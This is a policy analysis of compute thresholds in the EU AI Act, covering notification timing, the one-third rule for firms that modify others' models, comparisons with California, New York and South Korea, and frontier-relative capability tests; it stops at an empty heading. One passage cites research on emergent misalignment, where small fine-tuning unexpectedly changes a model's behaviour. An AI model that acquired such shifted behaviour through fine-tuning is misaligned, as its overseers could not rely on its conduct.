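The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can start before a model crosses the threshold, once "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission interprets this to mean that notification may be due before training is complete if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. This standard requires less than knowledge, and the Commission's guidelines do not specify a probability.

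Erben and colleagues infer from the limited public information that a developer is usually certain enough about the compute for a single planned run one to three weeks before final pre-training begins. They recommend that the developer first notify the authorities once it has decided how much compute to allocate, then submit fuller reports when training ends and when the model is final. The first notice gives the authorities time to prepare, but it can include little about the model's risks because the model doesn't exist yet.

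The deadline is harder to apply when a model is trained in stages. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with an estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later approves another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The developer now expects the total to reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two weeks start when it approves the new training, before that training has begun.

If the developer instead adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month with no fixed end, its estimate reaches 10^25 after four months. Because of the 30% margin, the true total may have passed 10^25 before the release, or may not pass it until about a year afterwards. Nobody can use the true total to identify the correct two-week period. In practice, the developer should notify as soon as it can foresee that its estimate will reach the threshold.

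The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. A provider that wants to rebut the presumption can add benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts of them. The European Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider barely over the threshold should have a somewhat better chance of rebutting the presumption than one far above it. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk, because it treats those measures as part of complying with the duties.

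### Thresholds of 10^26 outside the EU

Several other governments have set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. That figure appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California, New York and South Korea have since adopted the same figure.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | South Korea's AI framework act |
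|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations |
| Further condition | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Government criteria for technical advancement and risk |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |

SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by switching from one to the other. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, it has no express rule for synthetic data. A developer that spent 9 × 10^25 operations on training and 2 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data would exceed California's threshold of 10^26 under the EU's counting method, but could argue that it remained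 below the threshold under SB 53.

California's law also covers developers that have started training a model and intend to use more than 10^26 operations. A developer knows its own intentions, so this part of the trigger is easier for it to assess than what is "reasonably likely". It does not help when later work, unplanned at the start, takes a model over the threshold.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, relied more on costs. To be covered, a model had to meet a threshold of more than $100 million in compute costs as well as one of 10^26 operations. The bill also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation clause would have covered some student models that the EU's compute count leaves out. The later amendment adopted California's revenue test.

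South Korea's act applies to AI systems and leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new act of parliament. The threshold is 10^26 operations, but a system must also meet criteria for how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people. A developer may know its compute to within a few percent and still be unsure whether its system meets those criteria.

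A threshold of 10^26 also has an uncertain range, from about 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 with a 30% margin. But far fewer companies train models of that size, and those that do can afford engineers to measure their compute carefully. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only those for Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are above 10^26.

### How well compute tracks capability

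When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. More compute generally meant a larger, more capable model trained on more data. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models, and some yield much more capability per operation.

The clearest example is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its highest setting. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o and used less than a tenth as much compute for the extra training as for the original pre-training. It estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part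 of the gain came from using more compute to answer each question, which does not count as training compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' capability scores with their pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on pre-training loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

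These comparisons are a stronger objection to measuring only pre-training than to the EU's total, which includes reinforcement learning. But the EU's total counts all operations as if each contributed equally to capability. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^23 of effective reasoning training stays below the 10^25 threshold, while a weaker model with 1.1 × 10^25 of pre-training alone exceeds it. If developers keep using more compute for reasoning training, more of these models will cross the threshold, though perhaps after they have already become very capable.

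In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Many used far less, as IT之家 reports. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

This is strong evidence against treating 10^26 FLOP as the point at which frontier capability begins. A model trained with "less than 10^26" could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The evidence covers only one company, but it casts some doubt on the projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That projection assumed the largest training runs would keep growing about 4.6-fold a year. The paper's more cautious scenario had about ten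 models by 2027.

Better algorithms are another reason a fixed number of operations yields more capability each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. The estimates come from different methods and may not measure quite the same thing. Taken at face value, they imply that a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 would take about 1.6 × 10^23 to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later.

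Compute thresholds can also miss specialised risks and capabilities gained after training. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should be able to designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, because it could help with some steps towards a biological weapon. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that if a developer lets a model make many attempts at each problem once it is in use, 10^24 training operations might be enough for a capability that would otherwise need 10^26.

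Epoch AI and its co-authors still do not recommend abandoning compute. Developers allocate it before training, auditors can examine it afterwards, and authorities can compare it across companies. They also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. These are good reasons to use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine first, but weaker reasons to let it determine a company's duties. The AI Act's presumption uses the threshold for both purposes.

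### Whether to change the EU's threshold

Most of those who want the EU to change its training compute threshold want to raise it, even though the compute needed for a given capability is falling, which seems to be a reason to lower it. Supporters of a higher threshold and supporters of a lower one disagree more about its purpose than about the technology.

If the threshold is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. By the estimates above, it would now be well below 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, far more than the AI Office could examine closely with its present staff. A threshold meant to identify the frontier has to rise as the largest models grow. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits this second purpose better, since it refers to the most advanced models rather than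 a fixed level of capability.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 also covers older models that probably do not pose systemic risks. France and Germany have pressed for an increase to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The French company Mistral had two models on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The independent experts who helped draft the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice also asked for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

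Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26. When Erben and colleagues recommended it, it seemed safe to assume that the next generation of frontier models would exceed that figure. At that threshold, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen outside the presumption. The Commission could still designate them individually, but it would first have to identify them without an automatic notification.

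An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the 10^25 threshold in the following months.

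The European Commission moved faster with the lower tier's threshold, which it controls through its guidelines. After a consultation in April and May 2025, it raised the figure from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP in the final text that July, a tenfold increase noted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explained that some of the models behind the first figure were non-commercial research projects and did not represent what the Act was meant to cover. The final text appeared about two weeks before the duties began to apply. This left companies little time to adjust, but the higher figure could only help them.

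Frequent updates would keep the threshold closer to its purpose but make it harder to plan around. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year. Planning, training and refining a large model can take longer than six months, so the threshold could change mid-project. Raising it would do little harm beyond wasting some preparation. Lowering it could bring a developer into the upper tier for a decision made under the old threshold, perhaps a compute budget chosen specifically to stay below it.

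Erben and colleagues also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example to a tenth of the largest known training run. Grok-3's training run used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025. The formula would spare the Commission a political argument at each review. But it would replace a number published in the Act with one that depends on a rival's training run, whose compute outsiders can often only estimate. If the Grok-3 estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the threshold for every other developer would be wrong by the same factor.

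It would be safer for the Commission to publish each new threshold as a fixed number and apply any decrease only to training runs that begin after a set date. Developers would then know the threshold when they committed their money. Uncertainty in their own compute estimates would still be a problem, since changing the threshold only changes which models are close to it.

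## Modifying another company's model when its training compute is unknown

A firm that retrains another company's model has records of its own work but not of the original training, and its duties under the EU AI Act can depend on both. The Act does not specify when such a firm becomes a provider, and its recitals state only that a modifier's duties should be limited to the modification. The European Commission's guidelines give a threshold for when the firm becomes a provider.

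### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's general test, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from EU product law, which may treat a product as new if someone has overhauled it to change its original performance, purpose or type.

The Commission then gives an indicative number. If T is the original model's training compute and M is the compute used for the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

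M > T / 3.

A firm that does not know T should first try to estimate it. The Commission allows a fallback value only if the firm cannot be expected to know the figure, for instance because the developer has not passed it on, and cannot estimate it either. The threshold for M is then:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original is a model with systemic risk
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it is not.

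Most models in the upper tier used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and most in the lower tier used more than 10^23. The fallback threshold is a third of these values, so it is usually lower than a third of the model's actual compute, and a firm that doesn't know the actual figure faces a stricter threshold than one that does. This gives modifiers a reason to look for the figure, but the original developer loses nothing by withholding it.

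In the lower tier, a firm that becomes a provider takes on limited duties. Its technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it used. A firm outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A firm that releases the modified model under a qualifying free and open-source licence does not need the documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

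### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation,

T ≈ 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. A firm now trains the model on another 100 billion tokens:

M ≈ 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is only 2% of the threshold, so the firm is clearly not a provider.

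The number of parameters, P, appears in both estimates and cancels out. If the firm trains on d tokens and the developer trained on D,

M / T ≈ (6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D.

For a dense model that stays the same size, the firm becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, which here means more than five trillion.

Suppose the developer publishes the model's parameters but not the token count or the processor hours. The firm can count the parameters, but it can't use either of the Commission's estimation methods because each requires at least one of the missing figures. If the model is in the lower tier, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^22 and the same work makes the firm a provider.

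| What applies to the original model | Threshold for the modifier | Result for a firm using 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| Compute unknown, lower tier | 3.3 × 10^22 | Provider |
| Compute unknown, upper tier | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not a provider |

The first two thresholds differ by a factor of 63. If the firm's processors worked at the same rate as those in the Commission's billion-parameter example, it would reach the lower-tier fallback after about 19,000 processor-hours and a third of the original model's actual training compute after about 1.2 million. At USD 2 an hour, the firm could spend about USD 2.4 million before becoming a provider if it knew the token count, but only USD 38,000 if it did not. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page introducing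 the full text, firms that make minor changes do not have to comply, but whether this firm's changes count as minor depends on whether it can find the token count.

The firm can know that M is below a third of T without precise figures. If its estimates of M and T are each accurate to within 30%, M is certainly below the threshold when estimated M is less than about 18% of estimated T, and certainly above it when the ratio is more than about 62%. In the example, M is 0.7% of T, so the firm would reach the right answer even if its estimate of T were wrong by a factor of ten.

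But the Commission accepts only estimates that the firm judges accurate to within 30%. Read literally, the guidelines would make a firm use the fallback if it can prove that the original model's training compute is very large but cannot say how large. The firm would then be a provider even though it was certain that its modification used less than a third of that compute. It would make more sense to let the firm rely on a safe minimum for the original compute, since it only needs to show that its modification used no more than a third of the true figure. The Commission has not said whether it would accept this.

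### What the original developer must disclose

The Act requires two sets of documentation, and only the set for the authorities, in Annex XI, covers training compute. Annex XII, which lists what system builders must receive, requires the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, comes with a form that divides the information more finely:

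| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |

The authorities do not receive even this information automatically. They have to request it through the AI Office, and must keep it confidential.

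The firm in the example would need to know only the order of magnitude of the original model's training compute. A figure of 10^24 FLOP would mean that the original used at least about 3 × 10^23, depending on how the developer rounded it. A third of that is still more than twice the firm's 4.2 × 10^22. A developer could share this rounded figure without revealing much about its methods.

A modifier can also ask the original provider for more information. Signatories of the code promise to give downstream firms additional information that they need to understand the model and comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. A firm could argue that it needs the compute figure to determine its duties. But the commitment is subject to trade secrets, and it covers firms that build the model into an AI system, so a group that only retrains and republishes the model may not qualify. A written request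 is still worth sending, because getting no answer helps to show that the firm could not be expected to know the figure.

The public summary of training content is another possible source. Even providers of open models who are exempt from the documentation duties must publish it. In the European Commission's template (2025), a provider chooses one of three ranges for its text data: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It can also give an approximate size in another unit. According to the Spanish open-data portal datos.gob.es (2025), this level of detail conveys the scale of the training without revealing trade secrets.

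The top range would settle the example, because a 70-billion-parameter model trained on at least 10 trillion tokens used at least 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of which is 1.4 × 10^24. The middle range is almost useless because its upper end is 10,000 times its lower end. If the original model was trained on only a billion tokens, the firm would become a provider after training on a third of a billion tokens.

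Many summaries do not exist yet, including those the AI Office requested from more than 30 companies in August 2026. Until those companies publish them, firms that modify the companies' models cannot look up even the range.

### When the original model has systemic risk

A modifier that has to use a fallback value must know which tier the original model is in, because the two values differ by a factor of 100. Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to modify a model whose training compute it cannot find out. If the original is in the lower tier, which covers less advanced models, the firm is well over the threshold and becomes a provider. It would not become one by doing the same work on an upper-tier model, because it would be well under that tier's threshold.

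But a firm that does become the provider of a modified upper-tier model must notify the European Commission and take on all the other upper-tier duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

A modifier should normally be able to tell which tier applies from the Commission's list of models with systemic risk. However, a model enters the upper tier as soon as it meets the legal condition, which may be before it appears on the list. If the developer failed to notify the Commission, a careful modifier could check the list and still identify the wrong tier.

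The modifier must also count compute used to generate private synthetic data, but only for the upper tier. A firm that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 2 × 10^24 to generate such data would apparently exceed the upper-tier fallback threshold, although neither amount would do so alone.

In unusual cases, a modifier may have fewer duties if it doesn't know the original model's training compute. Suppose the Commission designates a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP as having systemic risk, and a firm uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. If the firm knows the original figure, its threshold is one third of that figure, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so it takes on all the upper-tier duties. If it can neither find nor estimate the figure, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, and it takes on none of those duties.

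A modification can also push a lower-tier model over 10^25 FLOP. When a developer builds a model from existing parameters, the Commission counts the compute used to train those parameters toward the new model's total. If the original used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 3 × 10^24, the modifier becomes a provider because it has used more than a third of the original's training compute. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities also applies.

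A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute can use the fallback to establish that it is a provider, but not whether the total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission offers no substitute figure for that total. The modifier would know that it must write documentation, but not whether it must also notify the Commission and assess systemic risks.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the upper tier. If the original used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total again exceeds 10^25, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original's compute and does not become a provider under the rule. This can happen whenever the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because adding a third to that figure gives exactly 10^25. The original developer did not carry out the extra training, so it is unclear who, if anyone, would have to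 assess the modified model. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider if the change in capabilities or risk was significant.

### Repeated changes and fine-tuning through an API

The Commission does not explain how to count several small modifications. Suppose a firm has to use the lower-tier fallback and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens in March and another 50 billion in September. Each round takes 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The Commission treats all later training by a model's own provider as part of one lifecycle, and by the same logic a modifier should probably add its rounds together. Counting them separately would be especially hard to defend if the firm had split one planned project into two.

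It is less clear how the threshold applies when different firms modify a model in turn. If each firm compares its work with the version it received, it can add just under a third of that version's compute without crossing the threshold. After three firms had done this, the model's compute would be almost 2.4 times the original figure, since (4/3)^3 ≈ 2.37. Signatories to the code are asked to name any earlier models that theirs is based on in its documentation form. But a firm below the threshold is not a provider and does not have to fill in the form, so the last firm in the chain may not know how much training came before.

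*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) addresses a similar problem with high-risk AI systems, which have their own rules on substantial modification. The paper was written for CERRE, a think tank on regulation, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. It proposes that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has amounted to a substantial modification, but warns that the checks would themselves be a burden. For general-purpose models, a running total of compute would be less burdensome, provided each firm passed its figure on to the next.

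Customers can also fine-tune a model through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer runs the training and usually keeps the resulting parameters. The European Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model, and says that control over the parameters may be an important factor. This suggests that the original provider would often remain responsible.

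That would be a sensible result, because the customer typically doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model or for its own fine-tuning. It knows how many tokens it uploaded, but probably not how many parameters the model has. The developer knows both figures. However, control over the parameters is only one factor, and the Commission gives no example of a customer that would count as the modifier.

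A company that modifies a model and keeps it in-house may avoid the duties altogether. According to Schnurr, the Act's recitals exclude purely internal use if it is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and does not involve a model with systemic risk. Schnurr points out that a back-office model can gradually become essential to a service for customers. The company could then become a provider without training the model any further.

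### The fixed thresholds in the April 2025 draft

The Commission first considered a rule that most modifiers could have applied using only their own records. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed presuming that a modifier was a provider if its modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the original model's compute. If the original model had systemic risk, a modifier that used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken on the upper-tier duties. These figures were a third of the draft's general thresholds for the two tiers, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP.

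The draft also had a test for modifications that brought a lower-tier model's total training compute above 10^25 FLOP, which would have closed the gap just below the upper tier. The test applied only if the modifier knew the original model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it, so a firm with no access to the figure would not have owed the upper-tier duties under this test. The final guidelines give such a firm a substitute number for the one-third rule, and the firm can become a provider as a result.

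The AI Office called the draft's upper-tier threshold forward-looking. The office assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk, and that few or none reached 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The fallback values in the final guidelines are the draft's fixed thresholds, adjusted for the tenfold increase in the general lower-tier threshold. If the Commission had kept the fixed approach, the firm that trained on 100 billion tokens would have known from its own records that it was a provider. The Commission accepted less certainty to exempt more firms, so under the final rule this firm may avoid the duties, but only if it can learn something about the original model.

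### Do the Commission's reasons hold up?

The European Commission chose a relative threshold mainly to treat large and small models equally. Training on the same data takes more compute if the model has more parameters, so a fixed threshold allows less training on a large model than on a small one. With the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a firm can train a dense model with a billion parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens before becoming a provider, but can train one with 70 billion parameters on about 79 billion tokens. The one-third rule removes this difference, but the fallback restores it for firms that don't know the original model's training compute.

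The relative threshold also lets a modifier use more data if the model's original developer used more. The Commission's annex includes a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and one with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion. A modifier becomes a provider after training the larger model on another 1.1 trillion tokens, or the smaller one on another 12 trillion. The difference would be justified if the same amount of new data changed a model less when it had already been trained on more. That may be true of ordinary text, but firms usually choose fine-tuning data to change how a model behaves.

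The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly. That is plausible, but modifications that use far less compute can too. OpenAI probably needed only a small share of GPT-4o's training compute to turn it into a reasoning model like o1, so an outside firm doing the same would have stayed well below the one-third threshold.

The Commission also considers it reasonable to ask for a copyright policy and a summary of the training data because a modifier that uses a lot of compute has probably used a lot of data. But by this reasoning, the one-third threshold is very high. The firm in the worked example trained on 100 billion tokens, roughly the length of several hundred thousand novels, and used only 2% of the compute that would have required it to publish a summary. The original developer's summary would not cover those texts either, so copyright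 holders would have no public record of their use.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. But a firm with a modest budget can exceed the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which applies when the original figure is unknown. For now, the rule may therefore apply more often to firms that could not find that figure than to firms that made unusually large changes.

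### Fine-tuners under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty by counting the compute each developer has used. It defines "frontier model" and "frontier developer" separately, and the two definitions have to be read together. Compute used for later fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model. On this definition alone, a firm that slightly fine-tuned a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have produced a frontier model.

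A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26-operation threshold. A firm that adds 10^23 operations to another company's model has not used that much. On the most natural reading, a fine-tuner does not have to count compute that others have used, so it can work out its status from its own records.

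Someone could argue instead that a fine-tuner meets the specification for a frontier model with inherited compute, because the specification includes the original training run. But that reading would make the words about the developer's own use of compute nearly redundant. It would also make a student who fine-tuned an open frontier model on a rented processor a frontier developer, although the law's revenue test would still spare the student the heaviest duties.

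This approach has its own gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. For now this is a small problem, because few companies would spend that much on improving someone else's model. It could grow if developers began to divide large projects between separate firms.

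### Tests based on risk

No one can tell from compute alone whether a small modification has made a model dangerous. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning unexpectedly changes a model's behaviour. A firm could also train a model on hate speech using very little compute. Some changes, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents, involve no training at all.

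Hacker and Holweg consider treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless thorough testing shows that its risks have not materially changed. They think this would follow the Act's logic but be too burdensome for many downstream firms. They instead propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or the review found major new risks.

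The AI Office's draft guidelines set fixed thresholds. The relative threshold, a third of the compute used for the original model, appeared only in the final guidelines, but the paper attributes it to the draft. The error does not affect the paper's main argument, since a harmful modification that uses little compute would fall below either kind of threshold.

In Hacker and Holweg's examples of the test, a model that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive would normally raise no major new risk, while one that retrieves them from a nuclear regulator's files might. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually be unproblematic, but fine-tuning on news reports about crimes could lead a model to make false accusations against real people. Hacker and Holweg would treat a firm that did the latter as a provider even if it had used little compute.

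A modifier could do most of this review without the original developer's records, because it knows what data it used and what the model is for. But two careful firms could disagree about whether a risk is "major", and a firm far below the compute threshold would still have to do the review. The test would also still depend on the original model's training compute, which the modifier doesn't know, because exceeding the compute threshold would be enough to make a firm a provider. The test would work better with a fixed threshold like the draft's, which a firm could check itself.

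Under the separate test for high-risk systems, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. To make this test more predictable, Schnurr recommends explaining which kinds of change matter, with examples of changes that are and are not substantial, and numerical thresholds where feasible. EU guidance on medical software already uses examples and a flowchart in this way.

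This test compares the modified system with an earlier assessment. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually lack one, because nobody has assessed them for a single defined purpose. A company that modifies a general-purpose model has the same problem. It can test the model before and after its own training, but it cannot easily tell which changes the original developer had already considered.

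Hacker and Holweg also call for a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. If the database included each model's compute, even to the nearest order of magnitude, most modifiers could apply the one-third rule without the fallback. It would also let later modifiers see how much training earlier firms had added.

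## Capability thresholds that move with the frontier

The AI Act puts models with "high-impact capabilities" in its upper tier whatever their compute. To determine whether its model has these capabilities, a developer has to know how capable both its own model and the best models are, and it may be unable to establish either. Even a complete database of compute figures would not provide this information.

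### A comparison with the most advanced models

The Act compares a model's capabilities with those "recorded in the most advanced models", a level the European Commission expects to move. If legislators had written a fixed level into the Act in 2023, they would have had to guess which abilities would still be unusual in 2026. A relative test avoids that guess, but a provider cannot apply it by studying only its own model.

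The frontier normally only advances, which limits the problem. Rivals' progress can move an unchanged model out of the upper tier but not into it. A provider whose model was clearly behind the best at release therefore has to watch its own updates more than other companies' launches.

The Act does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or whether a model must match them in everything. The leading models are good at different things. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164. A third model could equal Fable 5.1 at software engineering and be mediocre at everything else. It would match a capability of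 one of the most advanced models, but few people would call it one of them.

Article 51 requires capability to be assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", which the Commission can specify in delegated acts. Until it does so, the Commission recognises only two triggers for notification: crossing the compute threshold, and modifying an upper-tier model heavily enough to become its provider. On that reading, the provider of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP whose capabilities match the frontier owes the upper-tier duties on evaluation, risk and security, but does not have to notify the Commission.

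Article 52 is broader than the Commission's guidelines. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must notify when its model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. The Court of Justice could follow that wording over the guidelines, so a cautious provider below the compute threshold would notify anyway if its model came close to the most capable models.

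### Whether unreleased models count

In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan published capability scores for three unreleased Anthropic models, using the company's own version of the Epoch index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the scores as 175.8 for a model from August, 181.8 for one from September and 186.3 for one from November. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 179.4.

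A provider comparing its model with "the most advanced" would get different results depending on whether the internal models count. A model scoring 180 on this index would exceed every released model on Kaplan's chart but trail the best internal one by six points.

The word "recorded" could refer to published results or to anything in a developer's files, and the Commission's guidelines on classification do not define it. The Act offers some support for the narrower reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so an internal research model would not be a general-purpose model to compare others against. But the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and wants some notifications before training ends, so it evidently regards some unreleased models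 as within the rules.

The consequences favour the narrower reading more clearly. If internal models counted, they would raise the level that other models have to match. Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model on this index, might then lack high-impact capabilities because its own developer had a better one in-house. The legislature can hardly have intended secret progress to take public models out of the upper tier.

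A provider that wants to leave the upper tier would like to count unreleased models, but it could not get the evidence. Even Anthropic had no index score for the unreleased model that OpenAI had in November, as 机器之心 notes. Outsiders with special access may be unable to share what they learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

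Developers disclose some capabilities only in outline. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and exact timelines, for good reason. Another developer knows that at least two models helped find such weaknesses, but it cannot test whether its own model matches them. If "recorded" requires a result that others can check, this announcement does not meet the standard.

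### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but is much less capable than the best models can try to rebut the presumption in its notification. The European Commission strongly advises the provider to supplement benchmark results or forecasts with any other information relevant to the model's capability, such as its architecture, its training data and the tools it will use.

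The provider has a heavy burden of proof, because its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. If the model is still in training, its forecast capabilities are compared with that frontier, even though rivals may be well ahead by the time it is released. A provider that notifies early, as the Act requires, therefore has a harder case to make than it would at release.

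Article 52 also lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk even though it has high-impact capabilities. The argument must rest on the model's "specific characteristics", and safeguards do not count. If a model could help to design a pathogen, and filters blocking such requests were enough to take it out of the upper tier, the tier's rules would no longer require its provider to test the filters, repair them or report their failure.

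Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. But the Commission must also protect other companies' business secrets. If it relied on a rival's confidential test results, the provider might see only part or a summary of them, and would have to answer a comparison it could not fully check.

Providers' duties continue while the Commission considers their arguments, so they have no incentive to file weak arguments to gain time. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a provider with strong arguments must evaluate and secure its model for as long as the Commission takes to agree.

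After the Commission accepts a provider's case, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that its information was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse the decision. A provider whose case relied on forecasts might have to notify again a few months later if the finished model outperforms them.

### When the duties begin and end

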